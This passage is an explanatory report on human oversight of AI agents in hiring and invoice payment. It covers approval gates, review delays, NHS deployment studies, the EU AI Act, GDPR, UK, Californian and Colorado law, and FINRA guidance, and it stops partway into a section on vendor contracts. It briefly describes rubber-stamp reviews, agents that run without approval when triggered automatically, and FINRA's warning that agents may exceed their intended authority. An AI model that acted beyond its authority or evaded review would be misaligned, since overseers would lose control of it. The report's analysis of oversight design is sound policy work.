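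Screening résumés is on OMB's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. OPM considers that it will typically fall outside the category if the AI finds and summarises the evidence and an official makes the decision independently. The conditions are specific:

- The AI must identify the documents behind each conclusion, and the official must be able to open them.
- The official must review the whole application, not just the summary, and justify the decision from the original documents.
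- The agency must check samples of the AI's work for accuracy, paying particular attention to decisions that would eliminate an applicant.
- An appropriate official must document for the chief AI officer why the use isn't high-impact.

An agency that meets these conditions no longer has to carry out the seven practices, including the impact assessment. It must still confirm that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly, keep each hiring action auditable and let rejected applicants ask for reconsideration. The same conditions would apply to an agent that screened applications overnight and left its findings for an official in the morning.

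### When a gate only satisfies the reviewers

If human review can remove an agency's obligation to assess an AI tool, the agency has an incentive to add a reviewer who has no effect on decisions. OPM anticipates this and describes the test for high-impact use as "functional, not formal". If officials approve the AI's output without examining the record, the use is high-impact regardless of the formal procedure. An official who only restates the AI's reasons for rejecting an applicant has not reviewed the case independently.

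This is the right test, but it's hard to apply without giving up much of the time the AI was meant to save. Suppose 300 people apply and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or 50 hours in total. If the AI's references to the relevant pages cut that to seven minutes each, the official still needs 35 hours. Spending one minute on each summary would take only five hours, but by OPM's reasoning the AI would then be making the decisions, even though the signed forms could look the same as those from the 35-hour review.

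Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects more broadly in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards because it doesn't make the final decision. Several agencies have used similar reasoning in their published lists of AI uses. An official who reads the whole application after seeing the AI's recommendation may still give the recommendation too much weight. Testing the tool beforehand would help show whether its recommendations were unfair, but that is one of the practices the agency can now skip.

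OPM responds that agencies have been too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer argues that an employee who introduces AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. This plausibly explains delay, but the same incentive could also produce approval steps without any actual review, because a colleague's signature protects the employee from blame even if the colleague never opened the file.

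Reviewers can look for such gates before they approve an agent, starting with the time allowed for the work. If the finance manager has ten hours a month for 800 large invoices, each gets an average of 45 seconds. Reviewers can also ask to see the approval screen and check that it shows the original invoice, the order and the supplier's registered account, so that the manager can spot a mismatch. A manager who sees only "Matched: approve €6,400?" has to trust the agent. During the trial month, reviewers can plant a few false invoices to see whether the manager ever refuses one.

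Reviewers also need to check the settings the company will use. Staufer and colleagues found that new agents in HubSpot's Breeze require approval for actions by default, but that agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without it. A reviewer who saw only the default setting could approve the product without realizing that an agent running overnight can act without approval.

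## How much time does review add?

Security, compliance and legal reviews often hold up an AI project for a month or more, though the reviewers may spend only a few days of that working on it. Most published figures come from surveys by companies that sell software for managing data or AI risks. Government audits and two studies of British hospitals give better evidence, but the hospitals were installing tools that read scans, and reviews of agents could take longer.

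### The EMA survey

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, questioned 152 IT and security leaders in April 2026. Steffen (2026), in *The State of AI Friction*, reports that 82.9 per cent agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects from moving into production. That is 126 people, who then said how long the delays had lasted:

| Delay | Share of the 126 |
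|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% |
| Weeks | 28.6% |
| 1–3 months | 37.3% |
| 4–6 months | 22.2% |
| 7–12 months | 4.8% |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% |

Among organisations that had delays, two-thirds (66.7 per cent) reported one of a month or more. Steffen mistakenly treats this as the probability that an AI project will be held up for that long. The figure leaves out organisations that had no delays, and including them lowers it to about 55 per cent. Each respondent also gave one answer for a whole organisation, so an organisation with one slow project out of 20 would still count.

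EMA also asked how often organisations had deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns. For high-value projects, this happened frequently at 42.8 per cent of organisations and occasionally at 38.8 per cent, or 81.6 per cent in total. The wording of the answers may have raised the total. "Never" was not an option, and the only other choices were that the organisation had not yet tried to deploy such agents, or that it happened rarely because the organisation's security review was "highly streamlined".

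Of the organisations, 3.9 per cent had only chatbots or assistants that take no actions, and 27.0 per cent required a person to approve every action. Another 49.3 per cent let agents take specific actions within preapproved limits. The remaining 19.7 per cent had agents that plan and carry out workflows independently, although people may still check the results afterwards.

Steffen blames governance, not technology, for these levels of autonomy. But EMA didn't ask why organisations had chosen them, and the paper doesn't compare autonomy at organisations with long and short delays. A company that lets its agent pay only matched invoices under €5,000 might have chosen that limit even if review had been quick.

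The survey has even less information about lawyers. Its main question combined security with compliance, and its respondents worked in IT and security. When EMA asked who approves AI for production, 47.4 per cent named the chief information security officer and 35.5 per cent the chief information or technology officer. Another 7.2 per cent named a head of AI or an AI centre, and 2.0 per cent a change advisory board. Only 3.9 per cent named the legal, risk or compliance department, and another 3.9 per cent a risk or governance committee. Lawyers may advise these approvers, but the answers don't show how long the advice takes.

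Security reviews were a main obstacle for 55.3 per cent of organisations, but about 47 per cent also named the cost of infrastructure, and a similar share had difficulty securing sensitive data. Only two organisations (1.3 per cent) had paused their AI work over risk or compliance concerns. Reviews therefore seem to slow or narrow AI programmes much more often than they halt them, though that figure wouldn't include cancelled projects.

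Protegrity, a data-security vendor, commissioned the research, and the paper recommends the kind of data protection Protegrity sells. In *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026), a Protegrity vice president uses the results to argue that companies should address these delays. All the answers are self-reported, and EMA did not check them against project records.

Other vendors' surveys give similar or longer times. AvePoint's *Why 9 in 10 Organizations Delay AI Deployment by Almost 6 Months* reports that 86.9 per cent of organizations delayed a generative AI rollout. In ModelOp's *2025 AI Governance Benchmark Report*, 56 per cent of 100 AI and data leaders said that a generative AI project takes six to 18 months from intake to production, but that includes building it. In a survey by the software marketplace G2, 37 per cent of respondents said adoption was slow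 because of approvals, and 35 per cent said that proving value, training or educating stakeholders held it back.

### What held up five hospitals

The best measured example comes from the National Health Service (NHS). Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, followed five hospitals in England and Wales as they installed the same tool, which looks for spinal fractures in existing CT scans. The project already had its funding. These are the times from April 2022, when most of the hospitals signed the agreement:

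| Hospital | Months to data protection approval | Further months to first scan | First scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 12 | September 2023 |
| E | 6 | 13 | November 2023 |
| C | 11 | 9 | December 2023 |
| A | 13 | 7 | December 2023 |
| D | 13 | Withdrew | None |

Hospital B got its approval eight months before hospital A but analysed its first scan only three months earlier, because the IT work still took a year. If surveyed, staff might nevertheless have blamed the whole delay on "review".

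Much of the time was spent waiting. Each hospital had one contact for data protection, often with nobody to cover for holidays or sickness. Hospital D took four months to answer the first request to set up the software, and hospital E took six. At hospital B, an outside supplier wouldn't proceed until it had received £20,000 for IT support, but the project had budgeted £6,110 for the server and setup.

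Some hospitals also raised legal questions. Hospital D spent 12 months corresponding about whether the project counted as research or patient care, then raised concerns about indemnity and procurement before withdrawing. Hospital E asked about clinical liability, which the project team settled outside the data protection review. Vijjhalwar and colleagues didn't separately measure how long these questions took.

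A larger NHS programme, for AI that reads chest scans, also ran late. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospital networks expected to agree contracts by November 2023. The three networks studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Losing bidders caused part of the delay by questioning or legally challenging the decisions. Such challenges come with public procurement and have little to do with how risky the AI is.

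In the United States, too, procurement can take longer than any review of the tool. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that contracts can take two years to award and that contract approval alone can take up to a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These are officials' estimates of how long it can take, not averages.

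### Working time and waiting time

Few organisations record how many hours their reviewers work. Vijjhalwar and colleagues did not plan to count emails, meetings or staff time, and say that future studies should. TDAN's *AI Governance Reaches an Inflection Point* cites a survey by OneTrust, a vendor of privacy and compliance software, in which time spent managing AI risk had risen 37 per cent in a year. That percentage doesn't show how many hours the work took.

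Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* (2026) reports that reviewing one contract of any kind takes an average of 3.1 hours. The survey included 452 in-house legal professionals, according to CCCBA's *2026 State of AI for In-House Legal*. A contract for an agent that can make payments would probably take longer. But even ten times as long would be 31 hours, less than one working week, while a legal review can easily last two months.

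An extreme case is GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for US government data. Reviewers at FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them, spent 480 hours on it over nearly five years, according to *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken*, the security vendor Kiteworks' summary of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. That is 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. ProPublica reports that Microsoft failed for years to provide the encryption documents the reviewers had asked for.

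Committees that meet infrequently can create long waits even when nobody works slowly. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) describes a global financial company, which it calls FinCo, where regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk AI proposals monthly and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. On average, a proposal waits about two weeks for a monthly meeting and six and a half for a quarterly one. If the committee asks a question and postpones its decision to the next meeting, the total wait rises to about six weeks for a monthly committee and 19 for a quarterly one. At FinCo, a low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

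### Sequence and parallel

Delays also build up when each department waits for the one before it. Suppose the invoice agent needs a six-week security review, a four-week data protection review and an eight-week legal review:

| Arrangement | Security | Data protection | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–10 | Weeks 11–18 | 18 weeks |
| In parallel | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 1–8 | 8 weeks |

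The reviewers do the same work whether the security and legal reviews run one after the other or at the same time. If the security team cuts its review from six weeks to three, the company saves three weeks when the reviews run one after the other. It saves nothing when they run at the same time, because it still has to wait for the lawyers.

Reviews depend on each other, so the total time is usually somewhere between the length of the longest review and the sum of them all. If the security findings arrive at the end of week six and the lawyers need them for their last three weeks of work, the lawyers can't finish before week nine. If the security team makes the finance department withdraw the agent's access to email, the lawyers may have to reread the contract because the product is now different. When one department is likely to reject the agent outright, it makes sense for that department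 to go first so that the others don't waste their time.

The NHS hospitals had planned to do the data protection and IT work in parallel, but one couldn't start any IT work until it had data protection approval. Vijjhalwar and colleagues recommend a joint meeting at the start to agree on documents, timetables and responsibilities. In the chest-scan programme, a hospital's clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to assess the hazards with the team, which sped up approval. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a financial firm that put a risk officer on its data platform team from the first day. The team later passed a full audit with no findings.

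### Fast lanes and pre-approval

Sorting projects by risk lets low-risk ones skip most of the review queue. One highly regulated organisation in van der Meulen and colleagues' research assigns its AI projects to three tiers using a short intake form, which staff can assess without a meeting. High-risk projects go to the full committee, medium-risk ones can proceed on platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk ones can start immediately with approved tools. The organisation periodically checks whether projects' risk has changed, which matters because a small experiment can become a system that thousands of people use.

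A pre-approved pattern works similarly. The security team might approve any agent that reads a single mailbox, has its own account and can only write drafts. The next department would only need to show that its agent fits the pattern. An invoice agent that can make payments would not fit, so the company would review the payment tool but could skip the questions about the mailbox.

Companies and public bodies can also reuse evidence about a vendor. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* suggests that NHS purchasing frameworks could hold vendors' compliance documents for every buyer. This would help only if local reviewers accepted the documents. In the chest-scan programme, every supplier had already passed national checks, but many hospitals were unwilling or unable to process forms that didn't match their own templates. An expert on a panel for GAO's *AI in Small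 Business Contracting* (2026) described a similar problem in US agencies, where different authorising officials ask for different information about AI tools.

GSA (2025), which runs FedRAMP, said in August 2025 that authorisations took about five weeks, down from an average of over a year when reforms began in 2024. It credits less documentation, more automation and simpler decisions. FedRAMP (2025) describes the five weeks as "review time", so vendors should also allow time for their own preparation.

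FedRAMP also has a fast lane for AI services, though it selects them partly by demand. Services in the fast lane must be able to meet the requirements within two months of qualifying (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP listed ChatGPT Enterprise first, noting that more than five major agencies wanted it and that OpenAI planned to complete the "Low" security authorisation by early November. OpenAI (2026) announced the stricter "Moderate" authorisation in April 2026, eight months after GSA announced the fast lane.

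### When the model changes

Approval may not last long if the vendor keeps replacing the model. Suppose a new version comes out every 13 weeks and the company repeats its whole review each time. With the 18-week schedule, the next version arrives before the company finishes the review. The company can use the latest model with full approval for only five weeks under the eight-week schedule.

The US Department of War wants to move faster than either schedule. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a memo that makes deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Air University quotes the secretary, Pete Hegseth, as including "test and evaluation" among the barriers the department is removing.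 Removing a duplicate form would save time at little risk, but removing tests could leave the department unaware that a new model behaves differently.

When an agent's model changes, most companies can repeat just part of the review. A new model doesn't change the invoice agent's mailbox, credentials or payment limits, so the company needs to repeat only the tests with hidden instructions and past invoices. The agent can keep working because its conditions of approval require every payment to go to the finance manager until the new model passes. A new tool or a wider credential would need a fuller review. FedRAMP is testing a new notification process for significant changes to services it has already authorised, and expects the process to remove one of the largest barriers to government access to technology.

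### Whether the delay is worth it

A slow review can increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. FinCo's employees needed approval from the legal team and a committee to use the company's own secure chatbot, and frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools that had no review at all. The US Small Business Administration paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to review them and update its policies. The pause was still in force in April 2026, though GAO says small pilots had begun.

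Skipping steps can cause problems. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. As a result, they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. At hospital B, technical setup work exposed a fault that sent more than 100 copies of the same scan for analysis and flooded staff with alerts. The vendor had to write a patch after 12 weeks of troubleshooting. The data protection forms would probably not have revealed the fault.

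A review can take a long time without being thorough. Hospital A was among the slowest to approve the fracture tool, but its form had no section on whether the data use was lawful or how long the hospital would keep the data. FedRAMP authorised GCC High after five years despite serious reservations about the product's security, partly because FedRAMP lacked resources, according to ProPublica.

Companies can compare the cost of waiting with the loss a review might prevent. If the invoice agent would save 300 hours of staff time a month at €40 an hour, an eight-week delay costs about €22,000 and an 18-week delay about €50,000. If the main danger is a €500,000 fraud, the eight-week review has to lower the chance of that fraud by 4.4 percentage points to pay for itself, not counting the reviewers' own time. The 18-week review, which does the same work in sequence, has to lower it by 10 points.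 Neither schedule is likely to be worth it for an agent that only sorts emails.

None of these studies compares failures among similar projects that had long and short reviews, so we don't know how much harm the extra months prevent. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest tracking the time to each decision alongside risk incidents. A company could also record the hours each reviewer worked and what changed as a result. Twenty hours of security review would be worthwhile if they led the team to remove the agent's power to change bank details, but the company could cut a nine-week wait for a signature if the form came back unchanged.

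## When does the law require a human, and what must that person be able to do?

No general rule in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. The legal requirements depend on how a company uses the agent, especially whether the agent's decisions seriously affect individual people. For example, few special rules apply to paying another company €50,000 for machine parts, while many apply to rejecting a job applicant, even though a mistaken rejection might cost the employer nothing.

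The effect of human involvement also varies between laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk use stays high-risk however many people check it, and the company must arrange oversight because of that risk. Under European data protection law, the strictest rules apply only to decisions made without real human involvement, so a company can avoid them by having someone make the decision properly.

### Which agents count as high-risk

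A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The product rule covers AI that is a safety component in goods that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. The purpose rule covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes recruitment but not paying suppliers.

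The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement, such as adding an approver, "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, because it can't change the system's purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters who are free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

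The Act exempts some systems that do only minor work within a listed area, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. An agent that schedules interviews is exempt, and so is one that checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register and passes any problem to staff. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

Agents often combine several of these tasks. A hiring agent might extract details from CVs, score the applicants and book interviews with the best ones. Extracting the details or booking the interviews could be exempt on its own. But when linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission would assess them as one system, and it mentions agentic systems specifically. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the hiring agent into three smaller ones.

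General-purpose agents aren't built for one use. According to the European Commission, such an agent counts as high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs, so vendors have good reason to exclude recruitment clearly in all their materials.

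A company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives creating an agent to sift CVs as an example of a high-risk purpose. The original vendor must normally help by supplying technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the vendor owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. A human resources department could therefore be responsible for the design of an agent whose workings it can't examine. Procurement staff should check for such an exclusion before the department starts building.

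These guidelines are a draft, and the European Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary controls into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to do five things. For a hiring agent, they would need to be able to:

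- understand what the agent can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice problems, such as a sudden fall in the scores of applicants with foreign degrees;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 62 means a weak applicant or a CV the agent couldn't read;
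- disregard, override or reverse a result, or decide not to use the agent at all;
- intervene or stop the agent safely.

These rules do not require a person to approve every action. A provider could meet Article 14 with human approval for rejections, monitoring for the rest of the work and a stop button, if together these give people effective control. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In general, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can lift this requirement for some police and border work.

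Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

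A company can assign a person to oversee the agent and still not satisfy Article 26, because that person may lack one of these qualities. A recruiter who has never seen the agent make a mistake may not know what to look for. One who needs a director's permission to depart from the ranking lacks authority, and one who must clear 400 applications before lunch lacks support.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

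Articles 14 and 26 did not apply in December 2026. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Union postponed the duties in its July regulation, which has been in force since 27 July:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the July regulation made less demanding |
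| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

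If a hiring agent is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model share the exemption. This suits a machine that stays the same for ten years much better than an agent whose vendor replaces the AI model every few months, because a new AI model could count as a significant change. A company that buys a hiring agent now should therefore plan to meet Article 26 anyway.

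### When a decision is "solely automated"

Older law already limits what a hiring agent can do. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The July changes to the AI Act did not change the GDPR.

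Under Article 22's three exceptions, a company may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the law doesn't require a human to be involved beforehand, but the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the result.

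In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications. The employer may find it practically impossible to draw up a shortlist without first using automation to remove irrelevant applications, so automated rejection could be necessary. An employer with 300 applications would find that much harder to argue, because two recruiters could read them all in a week.

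A company that can't rely on an exception needs a person to take part in the decision. Under the same guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

The Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the company to give her information about its calculations and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because its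 customers decided whom to lend to.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. It reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, since the lender often can't explain a score that another company calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application.

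The court's reasoning in SCHUFA could apply to the vendor of a hiring agent. If the vendor sells applicant scores and employers reject nearly everyone who scores below 60, the vendor may legally be the one making the decision, even though an employee of each customer signs the rejection. But the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The court did not say how carefully recruiters must check an agent run by their own employer, and it gave no figure for how often a reviewer must disagree with the agent.

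A Dutch case is closer to that situation. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had examined the cases. The court decided that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on Article 22.

A signature shows that somebody approved the agent's decision, but not that they had the information, time and power to reach a different one. An employer would have better evidence if it kept a record of the documents each reviewer opened, the reasons they gave and the cases in which they overruled the agent. Those records would show that the review was real, but a careful reviewer can still miss the agent's mistakes.

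### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow solely automated decisions in most circumstances. These have been in force since February 2026. An employer no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. It must instead tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

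The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature isn't enough in Britain either. A company judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

The older restrictions still apply in substance to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. This matters for hiring because applicants often mention a disability or a role in a church on their CVs. A British employer could let an agent reject applicants overnight without a human decision, but the employer would need to keep such details out of the agent's assessment or have a specific legal ground for using them.

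In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in its *Tech Futures* series. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data, even when the agents act on their own. It expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions, and warns against giving them purposes so broad that they use more personal data than the task needs. The report explores likely developments and isn't formal guidance, so it doesn't set a level of human review for any particular kind of agent.

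The UK now requires human involvement after an automated decision, whereas the EU requires it before. The UK approach costs employers less, because only some rejected applicants will complain. But it gives weaker protection to applicants who don't know that an agent misread their CV, since a person will review the decision only if the applicant asks.

### California and Colorado

Neither state requires human approval of agents in general. (The Office of Management and Budget sets separate rules for high-impact AI at US federal agencies.) Both states regulate significant decisions about people, but they treat human reviewers differently.

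California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs, housing, loans, education or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to businesses that the state's consumer privacy law covers, mainly larger ones and those that trade in personal data.

A business falls outside the rules if its human involvement meets three conditions. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score and a "reject" button would fail the second condition.

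Without such a person, the business must give people notice before using the technology, explain on request how it affected them, and usually let them opt out. The business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. California therefore allows fully autonomous hiring decisions, as long as the employer can defend how well the agent works.

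In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a much narrower law, SB 26-189, before the original took effect. The 2024 act would have imposed a duty of care and annual impact assessments on companies that build or use high-risk systems. SB 26-189 drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining rules as covering transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

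Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers job applicants and employees who live in Colorado (Proskauer, *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*). A Californian employer could fall outside that state's rules if a recruiter studies each application alongside the agent's score. Colorado's law might still apply to an employer there that does the same, because the score could influence the decision.

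Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each of 300 rejected applicants counted as a violation, the maximum would be $6 million. The law should cover decisions from 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules by then. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI, which was pending in May, could also delay it.

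### A financial regulator's position

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, does not require human approval of every transaction. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warns that AI agents may act without human validation, go beyond the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that a firm can't easily reconstruct what happened.

FINRA's report suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, how to track its actions, and how to limit its behaviour. The report creates no new legal requirements. A firm's existing duty to supervise its business applies whether an employee or an agent places an order, and the firm has to work out which controls would satisfy that duty.

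Brokers are therefore in much the same position as providers would be under Article 14. They must be able to show that their oversight works, but can choose where to apply it. A firm might let an agent draft research notes freely but require approval before it sends a customer's order. FINRA's rules don't apply to a manufacturer that pays its suppliers, so its approval requirements are more likely to come from its own financial controls and its agreement with its bank.

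### Paying invoices and rejecting applicants

The invoice agent and a hiring agent can run on the same model, use similar tools and work through the same night, yet their legal reviews would look very different:

| Rules | Agent that pays invoices | Agent that rejects job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not a listed use | High-risk, with oversight duties from December 2027 |
| GDPR | Matters mainly for self-employed suppliers | A person must take a real part in each rejection, unless an exception applies |
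| UK data protection law | Matters mainly for self-employed suppliers | Full autonomy usually possible, with human intervention on request |
| California | Ordinary payments to companies not covered | Notice and other duties, unless a qualified person really decides |
| Colorado | Ordinary payments to companies unlikely to be covered | Covered if the agent materially influences the rejection |

For the invoice agent, the lawyers mainly need to know who the suppliers are. A limited company has no rights under Article 22, but a freelance designer does. If the agent refuses to pay the designer's €2,400 invoice, the refusal could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It wouldn't be enough for a clerk to just forward the agent's rejection email. The clerk needs to see the invoice and the order, and be able to release the money.

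The invoice agent could also become high-risk if the manufacturer expanded its use. One of the European Commission's examples of high-risk recruitment is a platform that ranks self-employed service providers and so determines which ones customers see. If the manufacturer let its agent score freelancers on punctuality and choose who gets the next job, the agent would be selecting workers as well as handling payments. The delegation of authority should therefore prohibit that use or require another legal review first.

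With the hiring agent, the biggest risk is having the human review the wrong decisions. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the agent recommends 50, and a recruiter carefully reads only those 50 applications. No human took part in the 950 rejections, which are the decisions that did harm. Under the GDPR, those rejections are probably solely automated, no matter how good the interviews with the other 50 applicants are.

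Checking a sample doesn't solve this. If the recruiter reviews 2 per cent of the rejections, 19 people get a human decision and the other 931 don't. Article 22 gives the right to each applicant, so the sample isn't enough even if it shows that the agent is accurate on average. The same evidence would be enough to justify letting the agent pay small invoices.

Reading all 950 applications at seven minutes each would take about 111 hours. The employer could instead use the agent only to find and organise evidence, rely on the contract exception if it really has too many applicants, or narrow the job advertisement so fewer people apply. All three options need a lawyer's attention, unlike a €500 payment limit.

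### Whether these rules suit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents poorly because it was drafted with more static systems in mind. Article 14 relies on a person understanding what a system is doing in time to stop it or reverse the result. An agent may act too quickly for that, or work with other agents in ways that nobody can follow. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it. Reversing the result requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist once the agent has sent money or published a document.

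They also read the two articles as leaving a gap, because providers must design oversight measures but Article 26 doesn't clearly oblige deployers to implement complex ones. Providers often depend on a model developer that doesn't have to disclose enough for them to explain the agent's behaviour. Close supervision also removes much of the benefit of an agent, which is that it can work alone.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a result that providers must achieve but leaves them free to redesign the agent, for example by delaying its actions or making it stop before each rejection. If no design gives people effective control, the agent shouldn't be rejecting job applicants, and a rule that leads to that conclusion is working properly. Supervision reduces the savings from automation, but the Act requires it only for uses in which mistakes can badly damage someone's life.

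The gap in Article 26 also looks smaller on a close reading. The article requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes sense only if deployers are expected to carry out those measures. The July regulation also improves the flow of information, at least where a vendor hasn't excluded high-risk uses.

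This reply is convincing for the hiring agent, which makes one identifiable decision about each applicant. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that books travel one day and answers customers the next. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses. The Commission's examples should now make many of those cases easier to classify, but they describe systems with a settled purpose. If a manager asks the general-purpose assistant to pick the best 20 of 200 CVs, the company may have started a high-risk use that no lawyer has reviewed.

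## How do contracts and insurance divide the risk?

When the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier and the company can't get the money back, its contract with the agent's vendor determines who bears the loss. The company may also claim on its insurance, but it will often recover little from either the vendor or the insurer.

### The usual software contract

Companies often buy agents on terms that lawyers wrote for software that people operate themselves. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing from an international law firm, explains why these terms tend to leave the customer with the loss. Suppose the company pays €24,000 a year for its agent, and the agent sends €40,000 to a fraudster. Four common terms stand in the way of a claim:

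- The vendor supplies the agent "as is", without promising that it is accurate, reliable or fit for the customer's purpose. Paying a false invoice may therefore not break any promise.
- The vendor gives only a narrow indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims. It usually applies to claims that the software infringes intellectual property, such as copyright, and not to a claim by an unpaid supplier.
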